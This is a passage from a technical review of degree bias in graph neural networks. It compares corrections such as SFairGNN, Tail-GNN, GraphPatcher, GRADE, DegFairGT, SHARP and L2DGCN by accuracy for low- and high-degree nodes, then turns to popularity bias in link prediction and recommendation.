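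Kang and colleagues had much worse results with an adversary. They adapted CFC so that the adversary predicted a node's exact degree, with each degree as a separate group. Accuracy fell on all seven networks, and the bias score rose on all but Chameleon. On Cora-ML it rose from 0.392 to 10.01, and on Amazon-Photo it averaged 51.24 with a standard deviation of 39.94. Many degrees have very few nodes, which gives an adversary little to learn from, so two broad groups seem a better choice for this approach.

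A more basic problem is that a node's degree affects how much information it receives. Adversarial training only pushes a GNN to make high-degree and low-degree representations look alike, which the GNN can do by discarding useful information about high-degree nodes. DegFairGNN's parity loss has the same weakness. Treating degree as a sensitive attribute can therefore help when a model relies too heavily on degree, but it does not directly make up for missing neighbours.

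### A retest in 2025

*Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation* compares DegFairGNN with other methods on six networks that were not in the original trial. The classes are paper and article topics or product categories, so there is less reason to see them as rewards for being well connected. The table shows equal opportunity gaps, in percentage points, for two product networks at r = 1.

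| Method | Amazon-Computers | Amazon-Photo |
|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | 18.3 | 11.5 |
| GRACE | 13.1 | 14.6 |
| DegFairGNN | 15.8 | 18.8 |

DegFairGNN had a smaller gap than the attention network on one product network and a much larger one on the other. GRACE, the contrastive method that alters graphs at random, had smaller gaps than DegFairGNN on both, although its design does not take degree into account. At r = 2, the two methods had almost the same parity gaps, with 9.6 points for DegFairGNN and 9.2 for GRACE on Cora, and 15.2 for DegFairGNN and 15.3 for GRACE on CiteSeer.

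The retest comes from researchers with a competing method, which adds edges to the graph, and they had less reason to find the best settings for DegFairGNN. Their results show that DegFairGNN's lead over other methods in the original trial does not carry over to every network. They did not test an ordinary GCN, DegFairGNN's default base, so the results do not show whether the correction made its base model fairer. They also did not test RawlsGCN or SL-DSGCN.

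### Separate attention for each hop

A model can also treat near and distant neighbours differently. *Marginal Nodes Matter* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one that proposed the label proximity score) does this in a model called SFairGNN. The paper defines a node's position mainly by closeness centrality, which is one divided by the node's average distance from all other nodes, so a node that is four steps from the others on average scores 0.25. Nodes that score below a chosen "margin line" count as marginal.

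SFairGNN first gives marginal nodes direct access to nodes several hops away. It keeps only the edges that touch at least one marginal node and follows them for up to h steps to build a separate set of neighbours for each distance. Node u, for example, would have the hub in its one-hop set and the hub's other neighbours in its two-hop set.

The model then applies attention within each set. The weight that node i gives to node j at distance h is

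$$\alpha_{ij}^{(h)} = \frac{\exp\big(f(W^{(h)}[x_i \,\|\, x_j])\big)}{\sum_{m \in N_i^{(h)}} \exp\big(f(W^{(h)}[x_i \,\|\, x_m])\big)}$$

where $[x_i \,\|\, x_j]$ joins the two nodes' representations end to end, $f$ is a non-linear function and $N_i^{(h)}$ is the set of neighbours at distance h. Each distance has its own learned weights $W^{(h)}$, so the model can learn that a direct neighbour and a node three hops away are informative in different ways. SFairGNN ends up with one representation per distance and takes the largest value of each entry. This worked better than averaging the representations or processing the distances in sequence.

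Han and colleagues chose not to use a fairness loss. They argue that a model can satisfy such a loss most easily by performing worse on privileged nodes, a problem called levelling down.

They tested the model on six networks, with 90% of nodes in the training set. The table gives accuracy (%), the standard deviation of accuracy across groups of nodes that differ in closeness (percentage points), and the correlation between closeness and the probability of a correct prediction.

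| Network | Accuracy, GCN | Accuracy, SFairGNN | Deviation, GCN | Deviation, SFairGNN | Correlation, GCN | Correlation, attention network | Correlation, SFairGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76.0 | 77.7 | 13.2 | 10.5 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| CiteSeer | 54.0 | 53.7 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| PubMed | 77.4 | 78.9 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| CoraFull | 49.2 | 50.2 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
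| Physics | 90.6 | 91.1 | 11.3 | 7.7 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Photo | 90.7 | 88.9 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

SFairGNN reduced the deviation on five of the six networks with little change in accuracy. Its correlation was 0.29 on Physics and hardly close to zero on CoraFull, although Han and colleagues describe all its correlations as close to zero. When they measured position by eigenvector centrality, which is high for nodes with well-connected neighbours, the deviation on Cora rose from 10.0 to 11.1 points.

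Ordinary attention did not reduce the disparity. The attention model had a stronger correlation than the GCN on five of the six networks and was less accurate on all six. If SFairGNN's attention helps, it is probably because it has more neighbours to weight. Han and colleagues did not test the added neighbours with plain averaging, so their results cannot separate the effect of attention from that of the added neighbours.

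Their results may also exaggerate the problem that SFairGNN solves. They replaced every node's features with random vectors that the model adjusted during training, because the real features often reveal the class and would mask the effect of structure. This isolates the role of the edges, but it leaves a marginal node with no description of its own, whereas in practice an obscure paper still has its text.

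The disparities generally shrank as Han and colleagues extended the neighbourhood to about four hops, but performance dropped beyond that because the expanded graph no longer resembled the original. The margin line worked best in the middle of its range, because setting it too low gave marginal nodes too little help and setting it too high added too many irrelevant neighbours.

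## Trials of corrections that add or remove neighbours

A developer can also change the neighbourhoods by giving low-degree nodes extra neighbours or removing some from high-degree nodes. In trials that report accuracy by degree, these corrections usually raised accuracy on low-degree nodes by a few percentage points, but several lowered it on high-degree nodes. On a network of Wikipedia articles, for example, one method raised accuracy by 1 point for low-degree nodes and lowered it by 11 points for high-degree nodes. On most networks, three methods from 2025 were more accurate overall than the models they modified, but the researchers did not report accuracy by degree for two of them.

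### Helpful and harmful links

Added neighbours can help a node in the same way as natural ones, by giving it more features to average over, which lowers its collision probability. They can also harm a low-degree node, because it has few correct neighbours to offset a wrong one.

Suppose a node has one neighbour, of its own class, and a classifier weights the node and each neighbour equally. If the features are as informative as in the earlier block-model example, the classifier is wrong 7.9% of the time. Adding two links changes the error as follows.

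| Where the two new links lead | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| Both to the node's own class | 2.3% |
| One to its own class and one to another | 15.9% |
| Both to another class | 50% |

If each new link has an 80% chance of leading to a node of the right class, the average error rises slightly, to 8.5%. The links help this node only when that chance exceeds about 82%. But if the node's existing neighbour belongs to the wrong class, two links with the same 80% chance cut the error from 50% to about 30%.

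Corrections differ in where the extra information comes from. Tail-GNN and GraphPatcher estimate it from patterns elsewhere in the graph. GRADE, DegFairGT and L2DGCN connect low-degree nodes to other existing nodes. Subramonian and colleagues also list a simpler proposal, which links every node to the same dummy node. This shortens paths between nodes, but the dummy node sends the same message to every node, so the message carries little information about any one node's class.

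### Tail-GNN: estimating the missing neighbours

Liu, Nguyen and Fang (2021), in *Tail-GNN*, treat the neighbourhoods of high-degree nodes as complete and those of low-degree nodes as missing some information. They assume that a node's representation differs from that of its complete neighbourhood by a "translation" vector, $r_v$, which the model can learn from high-degree nodes. For a low-degree node v, the missing information is then

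$$m_v = (h_v + r_v) - h_{N(v)}$$

where $h_v$ is the node's own representation and $h_{N(v)}$ represents the neighbours it actually has. The model adds $m_v$ to the messages that the node receives. All nodes share one basic translation, which the model scales and shifts to suit each node's surroundings.

To train Tail-GNN, Liu and colleagues make "forged" low-degree nodes by deleting some of the links of high-degree nodes. Like FairGNN, Tail-GNN trains against an adversary, which pushes it to make the representations of low-degree and high-degree nodes similar. Tail-GNN outperformed earlier methods in Liu and colleagues' own tests on five networks.

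The method depends on low-degree nodes being like high-degree nodes with links missing. That may be true of a new paper that researchers have not yet had time to cite, but it is less likely for a paper on an obscure topic, which may never gain more links. Deleting most of a famous paper's links also leaves its text unchanged, so it may still be a poor stand-in for an obscure paper.

### GraphPatcher: learning to repair damage

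Ju, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *GraphPatcher*, also train on damaged neighbourhoods, but only after training an ordinary GNN and freezing its weights. For each training node, they make a series of copies of its neighbourhood, deleting many of its direct neighbours in the first copy and fewer in each later one.

A second model, the generator, starts with the most damaged copy. It creates an artificial neighbour, with its own features, and attaches it to the node. The aim is for the frozen GNN to make the same prediction as it would for the next, less damaged copy. The generator then adds another artificial neighbour to match the copy after that, and so on. Its main training loss is

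$$\sum_{v}\sum_{m=1}^{M-1} \mathrm{KL}\Big(f\big(G'_{m+1}(v)\big),\ f\big(\hat{G}_m(v)\big)\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the frozen GNN, $G'_{m+1}(v)$ is the next damaged copy in a series of $M$, and $\hat{G}_m(v)$ is the most damaged copy with $m$ artificial neighbours attached. KL measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. Random deletions can produce very different neighbourhoods, so Ju and colleagues compare each repaired copy with several damaged copies at the same level. Another loss term matches the final result to the undamaged original.

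The generator trains on both sparse and nearly complete neighbourhoods. Once trained, it can add artificial neighbours to every node, so the developer does not need to choose a threshold for low degree. Most of the benefit came from the first four artificial neighbours.

The training targets are the GNN's own predictions, not the true classes, so the generator can at best restore the predictions the GNN would have made with more neighbours, including the wrong ones. It also adds no new information about a node, because it derives the artificial neighbours from the node's existing surroundings.

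### Gains for low-degree nodes and losses for high-degree nodes

Ju and colleagues compared GraphPatcher with Tail-GNN, ColdBrew and TuneUp. ColdBrew selects existing nodes as virtual neighbours. TuneUp takes a trained GNN and trains it further on a graph with many edges deleted, using the GNN's own predictions as extra labels.

The low-degree and high-degree groups are the bottom and top thirds of nodes by degree. Each cell lists the low-degree result first. The GCN column gives accuracy in percent, and the other columns give the change from the GCN in percentage points.

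| Network | GCN | ColdBrew | Tail-GNN | TuneUp | GraphPatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 73.3 / 86.8 | +0.6 / −2.0 | −2.1 / −2.7 | +1.2 / +0.3 | +4.8 / +1.2 |
| CiteSeer | 64.9 / 77.3 | +0.7 / −1.9 | −7.2 / −2.4 | +0.3 / −0.3 | +2.4 / −0.6 |
| Pubmed | 76.9 / 80.8 | +0.8 / −2.2 | −1.5 / −2.1 | +0.3 / +0.9 | +2.1 / +3.0 |
| WikiCS | 73.0 / 83.4 | +1.0 / −11.4 | +1.4 / −4.5 | −0.4 / −0.3 | +1.1 / +0.1 |
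| Amazon-Photo | 75.6 / 84.1 | +0.6 / −7.0 | +1.6 / −3.8 | +0.5 / −2.5 | +2.3 / +0.1 |
| Coauthor-CS | 84.6 / 90.2 | +1.0 / −8.0 | +0.5 / −3.5 | +0.1 / +0.5 | +2.2 / +0.4 |
| arXiv | 63.2 / 80.5 | −0.1 / −9.9 | out of memory | +0.2 / −0.4 | +0.9 / +0.2 |

ColdBrew lowered accuracy on high-degree nodes in all seven networks, and its gains for low-degree nodes never exceeded 1 point. Tail-GNN made predictions worse for both groups on the three smaller citation networks. Ju and colleagues suggest that these methods train mostly on low-degree nodes and so lose accuracy on the high-degree nodes that a GCN already handles well. They argue that this only creates a new bias, against high-degree nodes.

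Measuring only the gap would miss these losses. On WikiCS, ColdBrew narrowed the gap almost entirely by losing accuracy on high-degree nodes. It was 74.0% accurate on low-degree nodes and 72.0% on high-degree nodes, a gap of 2 points in favour of low-degree nodes. GraphPatcher's gap was 9.5 points in favour of high-degree nodes, but it was just as accurate as ColdBrew on low-degree nodes and 11.5 points more accurate on high-degree nodes.

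GraphPatcher narrowed the gap between low- and high-degree nodes on Cora only from 13.6 to 9.9 points. On Pubmed, the gap widened from 4.0 to 4.9 points, although predictions improved for both groups. Ju and colleagues also tested two heterophilic networks, Chameleon and Actor, where the GCN's gap was only 0.1 points. GraphPatcher raised low-degree accuracy by 0.4 points on Chameleon and 2.0 points on Actor, with almost no effect on high-degree nodes.

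The gains were smaller with other base models. Across the same seven networks, GraphPatcher raised low-degree accuracy by an average of 1.7 points for a graph attention network and 1.1 for GraphSAGE, compared with 2.2 for the GCN. The bias also depended on the base model. On Coauthor-CS, GraphSAGE was more accurate on low-degree nodes (74.5%) than on high-degree nodes (69.2%).

### Contrastive learning and the degree gap

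Contrastive learning, which HTAD combined with training on labels, can also work without them. The model learns to match each node's representations in two altered versions of the graph and to keep those of different nodes apart. A simple classifier then learns the classes from these representations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Uncovering the Structural Fairness in Graph Contrastive Learning* that two such methods, DGI and GraphCL, had a smaller gap between low-degree and high-degree nodes than a GCN trained on labels.

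The experiment used 20 labels per class and tested the models on 1,000 nodes with fewer than 50 edges. On Cora, a straight line fitted to the average accuracy at each degree rose by 0.91 points per edge for the GCN and 0.14 for DGI. On CiteSeer, it rose by 1.35 for the GCN and 1.03 for DGI.

The fitted lines overstate the benefit for low-degree nodes. On Cora, the GCN's line runs from 54% for nodes with one edge to 62% for nodes with ten, whereas DGI's stays near 75%. But the GCN's overall accuracy in this setting was 74.2%, and 96% of Cora's nodes have fewer than 11 edges, so its accuracy on those nodes must have been much higher than the values on the line. DGI's overall accuracy was 75.9%, so its advantage on low-degree nodes was probably closer to 2 points than to 20. A few averages at high degrees, each based on very few nodes, probably tilted the GCN's line.

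Ju and colleagues provide better evidence because they compare thirds of the nodes. They tested three methods that learn without labels, DGI, GRACE and ParetoGNN, on Cora, Pubmed and WikiCS. In eight of the nine comparisons, all except DGI on Pubmed, the accuracy gap between high- and low-degree nodes was smaller than the GCN's, and accuracy on low-degree nodes was higher. On Cora, DGI matched the GCN on high-degree nodes and was 5.2 points more accurate on low-degree nodes.

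The advantage of contrastive methods may depend on having few labels. *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* (Hu, Bo and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRACE, a contrastive method, was less accurate than an attention network on PubMed nodes with one to five edges. On nodes with one edge, GRACE scored 80.2% and the attention network scored 83.6%. The attention network's overall score of 87% suggests that it trained on far more than 20 labels per class. Wang and colleagues found that contrastive methods tended to beat the GCN when both had 20 labels per class, and suggested that a GCN benefits more from extra labels.

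Wang and colleagues explain the smaller gap by how contrastive learning arranges the representations. Altering the graph can give a low-degree node more links within its own community, and matching its two versions draws it towards that community and away from the boundary with others. For a one-layer GCN whose communities are far enough apart, they prove that the error of a simple classifier satisfies

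$$\mathrm{Error} \leq (1-\alpha) + R_\varepsilon$$

where α is the share of each community that forms a tight core. $R_\varepsilon$ is the share of nodes whose representations differ by more than ε between altered versions of the graph, and contrastive training tends to reduce it.

This bound covers the total error over all nodes. It does not show that low-degree nodes benefit most, or that a GCN trained on labels would do worse. Another possible reason is that every node contributes one term to the contrastive loss, regardless of its degree or distance from a labelled node.

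### GRADE: different changes for low and high degrees

Wang and colleagues' own method, GRADE, replaces random changes to the edges with targeted ones. For a low-degree node v, it picks another node s with a similar representation and mixes their neighbourhoods:

$$p(u) = (1-\phi)\,p(u \mid v) + \phi\,p(u \mid s)$$

Here $p(u \mid v)$ is one divided by the number of v's neighbours if u is one of them, and zero otherwise. The weight φ is the similarity between v and s, with a maximum of 0.5. GRADE then draws a new set of neighbours from this mixture. If v has one neighbour, s has four different ones and φ is 0.4, v's neighbour has a probability of 0.6 and each of s's neighbours has a probability of 0.1.

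GRADE keeps only some of a high-degree node's neighbours, favouring those with representations similar to its own. This tends to remove links to nodes of other classes. Training otherwise follows the usual contrastive method.

On Cora, CiteSeer and two Amazon product networks, GRADE was more accurate than the GCN whether labels were few or many. With 20 labels per class, GRADE raised accuracy from 74.2% to 77.2% on Cora and from 53.8% to 59.4% on CiteSeer. In plots for Cora, accuracy improved for both low-degree and high-degree nodes, with no sign of levelling down.

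Wang and colleagues measured bias by averaging accuracy at each degree and taking the variance of those averages. With many labels, GRADE reduced this variance from 1.70 to 0.48 on Cora but only from 1.85 to 1.52 on CiteSeer. The reduction on Cora is little evidence of a benefit to low-degree nodes. The mean of the per-degree averages rose by 6.8 points there, but overall accuracy rose by only 1.1. Low-degree nodes make up most of the test set, so most of the 6.8-point gain must come from degrees with few nodes, which are usually high degrees.

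In a later comparison by Hoang, Jeon and Lee, *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation*, GRADE's targeted changes were not always fairer than GRACE's random ones. GRADE's equal opportunity gap was smaller than GRACE's on Amazon-Computers (11.3 points against 13.1) and Amazon-Photo (12.9 against 14.6). But when the groups were the top and bottom 30% of nodes, its gap was larger on Cora (12.2 against 9.5) and CiteSeer (17.0 against 10.6).

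### DegFairGT: new links within a community

Hoang and colleagues also propose their own correction, the degree-fair graph transformer, or DegFairGT. A graph transformer uses attention between nodes that need not share an edge. DegFairGT first sorts nodes into five clusters by their features. A node's candidates for new links are the nodes in its own cluster that are within a few hops. Each candidate pair has the score

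$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}$$

and the model keeps or creates an edge with probability $0.8A_{ij} + 0.2D_{ij}$, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the edge already exists and 0 if not. Two candidates with one edge each have a 20% chance of gaining a link, while two with 16 edges each have a chance of about 1%. An existing edge between different clusters has a 20% chance of disappearing.

Hoang and colleagues describe this score as favouring nodes with similar degrees, but it only favours low degrees. A pair of nodes with 1 and 16 edges gets the same score as a pair with 4 edges each.

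The attention step also accounts for how many neighbours two nodes share at each distance. To preserve the overall structure, the model learns to reproduce the original node features and the probabilities of moving between nodes in a few random steps. A separate penalty keeps the altered graph close to the original.

Hoang and colleagues tested DegFairGT on six networks, with 60% of nodes in the training set. For three of these networks, the table gives the equal opportunity gap, in percentage points, between the top and bottom 20% of nodes by degree.

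| Method | Amazon-Computers | Amazon-Photo | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | 18.3 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| Plain graph transformer | 16.4 | 10.6 | 13.0 |
| DegFairGT | 12.2 | 11.1 | 9.3 |

DegFairGT clearly reduced the gap on Amazon-Computers, but GRADE and another graph transformer had slightly smaller gaps there. On Amazon-Photo, the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

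The largest improvement was on Cora, where the gap was 14.1 points for the plain transformer and 4.3 for DegFairGT. The second figure is suspiciously low, because even a model with no disparity and 87% recall in every class would have an average gap of about 10 points by chance. This is because a test set of 20% of Cora has only about 542 nodes, which leaves about 108 in each group, or 15 per class. The reported figure may therefore cover more nodes than the test set.

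These trials also give direct evidence that badly chosen links make predictions worse. When Hoang and colleagues removed the clustering step, so that new links could join nodes with unrelated features, the model did worse than a version with neither new links nor the special attention. On Amazon-Photo, accuracy was 92.8% without clustering and 94.2% for the simpler version, and the parity gaps were 12.4 and 9.3 points. The model without clustering also did worse on Cora and Amazon-Computers. Adding too many new links lowered accuracy too. On Amazon-Computers, it fell from 91.5% to 86.2% when the weight of the new links was raised from 0.2 to 0.8.

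With clustering on Cora, adding the new links to the simpler version cut the parity gap from 5.9 to 3.5 points, and then adding the special attention made almost no difference. On Amazon-Computers, the new links alone had almost no effect on the gap.

DegFairGT was 0.6 to 4.1 points more accurate overall than the plain transformer on five of the six networks, and 0.9 points less accurate on Pubmed. Hoang and colleagues do not report its accuracy for each degree group, so it is unclear how much low-degree nodes gained or whether high-degree nodes lost accuracy.

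### HAR: more comparisons without new edges

Hu and colleagues give low-degree nodes more training information without adding links between them. In ordinary contrastive learning, a node's only "positive" is a second version of itself, and every other node is a "negative" that the model pushes away. Their Hardness Adaptive Reweighted (HAR) loss makes every node of the same class a positive, so a node with one neighbour can learn from many members of its class, however far away they are.

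The loss for node i is

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\mathrm{POS}_i}{\mathrm{POS}_i + \mathrm{NEG}_i}$$

where $\mathrm{POS}_i$ and $\mathrm{NEG}_i$ are weighted sums of its similarity to positives and negatives. HAR gives extra weight to the node's own second version and to negatives that closely resemble the node, since these are the ones the model is most likely to confuse with it. Hu and colleagues found that low-degree nodes were more common among the most heavily weighted negatives than they were without the weights. This could explain why low-degree nodes benefit.

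HAR requires a class label for every training node. When some labels are missing, a two-step procedure called SHARP trains on the labelled nodes, predicts the classes of the others, and continues training on those predictions.

Hu and colleagues tested SHARP on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and WikiCS. With an attention network as the base and all training labels available, the overall score rose from 83.5% to 87.7% on Cora and from 86.9% to 89.3% on PubMed. It rose by less than half a point on CiteSeer and WikiCS. The next table gives results by degree on PubMed, in percent. The "equal weights" column shows an earlier method that also treats nodes of the same class as positives but does not reweight them.

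| Degree | Test nodes | Attention network | Equal weights | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 483 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| 2 | 153 | 88.2 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| 3 | 79 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| 4 | 40 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 35 | 88.6 | 91.4 | 89.7 |
| 6 | 28 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| 7 | 14 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 92.9 |

SHARP raised accuracy by 3.4 points for nodes with one edge, and the extra positives alone accounted for more than half of that gain. With the rows combined, accuracy rose by 3.5 points for nodes with one or two edges and by 2.3 points for nodes with three to seven. The gap between these two groups fell from 6.6 to 5.5 points, a change equivalent to about two nodes in the smaller group. SHARP helped low-degree nodes, but such a small change is weak evidence that it helped them more than others.

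Hu and colleagues left out nodes with more than seven edges because there were too few at each degree to give reliable figures, although combining them into one group would have given a larger sample. The results therefore do not rule out losses among these nodes. SHARP helped less when fewer than about 30% of the training nodes had labels.

### L2DGCN: new neighbours and guessed labels

*L2DGCN* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where each class has only a few labels. It combines changes to the graph with extra labels. A "teacher" uses label propagation to guess the classes of unlabelled nodes. A "student" model changes the graph, makes its own predictions and adds high-confidence guesses to the training set. The process can repeat several times.

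To change the graph, the student marks the nodes with the lowest degrees, up to 12% of the total. It deletes any edge between two marked nodes, then links each marked node to the nodes most similar to it. Zhang and colleagues reason that a wrong edge does the most damage to a node with few other edges. The deletion rule does very little in a sparse network. If at least 12% of nodes have at most one edge, it can delete an edge only between two nodes that have no other edges, so most of the effect must come from the added neighbours.

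With three labels per class, L2DGCN had higher overall accuracy than a GCN on Cora (78.5% against 56.3%), CiteSeer (69.0% against 47.6%) and Pubmed (74.8% against 59.2%). With 20 labels per class, the gains were smaller, from 3.7 to 6.1 points. L2DGCN also outperformed the GCN on two co-authorship networks and Amazon-Photo.

It is unclear how much of L2DGCN's gain over the GCN comes from correcting degree bias, because L2DGCN also uses a contrastive loss that draws nodes towards the average representation of their class. With three labels per class, removing that loss lowered accuracy on Cora by more than 20 points, about as much as the whole gain. Changing the graph mattered more than choosing reliable guesses in some settings and less in others. As with SL-DSGCN, a method that reduces the shortage of labels can help low-degree nodes without doing much about degree itself.

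Low-degree nodes almost certainly benefited on Cora, since they make up most of the network and overall accuracy rose by 22 points. But Zhang and colleagues report no results by degree, so the gap between low-degree and high-degree nodes could have narrowed or widened. They also did not compare L2DGCN with other corrections for degree bias.

Sun, Li and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Degree Graph Neural Networks via Joint Training and Improved Message Passing*, apply a similar idea to graphs that are sparse throughout. They build a second graph from the learned representations and train the model on both graphs together, so it does not depend on the added links alone.

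### Computing costs

Choosing new neighbours from the whole graph takes a lot of computation and memory because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. Pubmed's 19,717 nodes form a table of about 390 million similarities, or about 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. A table for a million nodes would take up four terabytes. The basic forms of GRADE, HAR and L2DGCN all compare nodes across the whole graph. The computation in DegFairGT's attention step also grows quadratically, which Hoang and colleagues call infeasible for extremely large graphs. They suggest dividing the graph into parts or using a form of attention that needs less computation.

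Tail-GNN avoids this problem in principle, since Liu and colleagues found that its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. But it ran out of memory on arXiv when Ju and colleagues tested it on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

GraphPatcher handled arXiv on the same card because it works on one node's surroundings at a time. It also suits a company that already has a trained GNN in use, since only the generator needs training. But each prediction takes more computation, because the system has to generate artificial neighbours first.

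### Why the results do not give a ranking

Results for the same network are not comparable across papers, even when the number of labels is the same. Three of the trials used Cora with 20 labels per class, and the ordinary GCN's accuracy varied by 7 percentage points among them. Accuracies are given as percentages and gains as percentage points.

| Correction | GCN in the same trial | With the correction | Gain |
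|---|---|---|---|
| GraphPatcher | 81.2 | 84.2 | 3.0 |
| L2DGCN | 77.9 | 83.9 | 6.1 |
| GRADE | 74.2 | 77.2 | 3.0 |

GraphPatcher has the highest accuracy, and L2DGCN has the largest gain. GRADE, even with its correction, is less accurate than the uncorrected GCNs in the other two trials. The three teams chose different test nodes. They may also have tuned the GCN with different amounts of care, and any correction looks better against a weak baseline.

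The same method can also give different results when different teams test it. On Chameleon, Tail-GNN was 3.6 points more accurate than a GCN in the later trial by Liu and colleagues, who designed Tail-GNN, but 0.4 points less accurate in the trial by Ju and colleagues. Liu's team trained on 60% of the nodes and Ju's team on 10%.

The trials also use different measures. Ju and colleagues compare accuracy between thirds of the nodes, Hoang and colleagues compare predictions and recall between fifths, and Wang and colleagues use the variance across single degrees. Figures can also change when other papers cite them. Ju and colleagues report that GraphPatcher improved low-degree accuracy by "up to 6.5%", but Zhang and colleagues cite this as the average improvement. The 6.5% is relative to the GCN's accuracy and equals 4.8 percentage points on Cora.

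A fair ranking would need one team to test all the methods on the same nodes and report accuracy separately for low-degree and high-degree nodes. Ju and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but it predates the 2025 methods, and none of the three papers that introduced them tested GraphPatcher.

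## Link prediction and recommendation in benchmarks and simulations

Bias can compound in link prediction because a predicted link may become a real one. When a social network suggests a well-connected member to others and some of them accept, that member's degree rises, and the next predictions are based on the changed graph. A common GNN design tends to give higher scores to links between high-degree nodes, and methods that do this score better on the usual benchmark test. But the evidence comes from fixed datasets, and researchers have mostly argued that the bias grows over repeated rounds without measuring the growth. Two studies from 2026 find that network structure also affects fairness between groups recorded in the data, such as men and women.

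### How recommendations can widen differences in degree

Preferential attachment is the tendency of new links to go to nodes that already have many. If a node's chance of gaining each new link is proportional to its degree, a node with 40 links gains ten new ones for every one that a node with 4 links gains. The difference between their degrees grows, but the ratio stays at about ten to one.

A recommender that ranks candidates can have a stronger effect. If it shows each member the ten highest-scoring candidates, and scores depend mainly on degree, everyone in the same community sees much the same ten names. The eleventh candidate appears on hardly any lists, despite having almost as many contacts as the tenth.

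Equal accuracy does not rule this out. Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2023), in *Networked Inequality*, point out that a model can predict links equally well for nodes of every degree and still give high-degree nodes higher scores. They also cite work by Wang and Derr in which link prediction was often more accurate for low-degree nodes, the reverse of the usual pattern in node classification. Their own concern is roughly that the average score should not depend on degree:

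$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{y}_{uv} \mid d_u = d\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{y}_{uv} \mid d_u = d'\big]$$

where $\hat{y}_{uv}$ is the score for a link between nodes u and v, and $d$ and $d'$ are any two degrees. This condition does not require a sensitive attribute.

### Link scores that rise with degree

A GNN often scores a possible link by taking the dot product of the two nodes' representations. For a GCN with the symmetric filter, Subramonian and colleagues derive an approximation for two nodes in the same social group:

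$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_i^\top h_j\big] \approx C\,\sqrt{\hat{d}_i\,\hat{d}_j}$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is the number of links node i has within its group, and $C$ is the same for every pair in the group.

The square roots come from the filter. After enough rounds of message passing within a well-connected group, node k's weight in node i's representation approaches $\sqrt{\hat{d}_i \hat{d}_k}$ divided by the sum of all degrees in the group. All of i's weights share the factor $\sqrt{\hat{d}_i}$, so i's representation is approximately $\sqrt{\hat{d}_i}$ times a vector shared by all nodes in the group. The dot product of two representations multiplies their factors, so for the same partner, a node with 16 links in the group scores four times as high as a node with one.

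The approximation requires groups with few links between them and short paths within them. Even then, the theorem guarantees little for a sparse network. In a group of 1,000 nodes with an average degree of 4, the predicted weight between two average nodes is 0.001. With two layers, the theorem's error bound is at least $\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is smaller when a random walk spreads through the group faster. A $\lambda$ of 0.3 would be low for such a sparse group, but the bound would still be at least 0.09, or 90 times the predicted weight.

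Subramonian and colleagues trained GCNs on ten citation, collaboration and social networks, treating the connected parts of each class as the social groups. For models with four layers, the correlation between the predicted and actual scores was 0.94 on a network of LastFM users, 0.86 on Cora and 0.75 on a network of English-language Twitch users. These correlations somewhat overstate how well the predictions fit, because they estimated a separate scale for each group from the same scores.

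The match was weaker when a small neural network replaced the dot product. The correlation was still 0.83 on Cora, but only 0.46 on the same Twitch network and 0.37 on CiteSeer. A learned scoring function can evidently depend less on degree, or use it differently.

Plain averaging removes the factor $\sqrt{\hat{d}_i}$, so the theory predicts the same score for every pair in a group. Actual scores varied, but they did not rise with degree. The choice of filter therefore matters a great deal in link prediction, although it made little difference to the disadvantage of low-degree nodes in the theory of node classification.

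Subramonian and colleagues then measured how this affects different subgroups by comparing the average link scores of two subgroups within each social group, such as papers from the United States and from China within one research field. They also tried adding the gap between the two averages to the training loss as a penalty. The table compares the penalty at its strongest setting with changing the filter. AUC is the probability that a model scores a real link above an unlinked pair, so 0.5 is chance.

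| Network | Symmetric filter, gap | AUC | With penalty, gap | AUC | Plain averaging, gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 0.013 | 0.752 | 0.000 | 0.753 | 0.000 | 0.583 |
| Research papers | 0.145 | 0.778 | 0.072 | 0.741 | 0.090 | 0.758 |
| Bank clients | 0.045 | 0.912 | 0.012 | 0.876 | 0.015 | 0.883 |

Plain averaging achieved much of what the penalty did on the paper and bank-client datasets, with a slightly higher AUC. It also doesn't require information about nationality or gender. On the basketball-player dataset, it closed the gap but predicted links only a little better than chance.

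When a developer cannot retrain a model, Subramonian and colleagues suggest dividing each score by $\big(\sqrt{\hat{d}_i\hat{d}_j}\big)^{\alpha}$, with α between 0 and 1, though they did not test this.

### Popularity in product recommendation

Recommenders often use a graph whose nodes are users and items, with an edge between each user and every item they have chosen. An item's degree is its popularity. In *How Graph Convolutions Amplify Popularity Bias for Recommendation?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied LightGCN, a simple GNN for such graphs that uses the symmetric filter and scores each user–item pair by a dot product. They counted the most popular 20% of items as popular and the rest as the tail.

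Adding layers to LightGCN raised its overall recall on data from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, but considerably reduced the share of tail items (the less popular ones) in its recommendations. Recall here is the share of a user's held-out choices that appeared among the top 20 recommendations. Message passing made the lists more accurate on average by recommending more popular items.

Chen and colleagues trace this to training. They define an item's influence on a user as the effect of that item's training loss on the user's representation, and derive

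$$\text{influence of item } i \;\propto\; d_i^{3/2}$$

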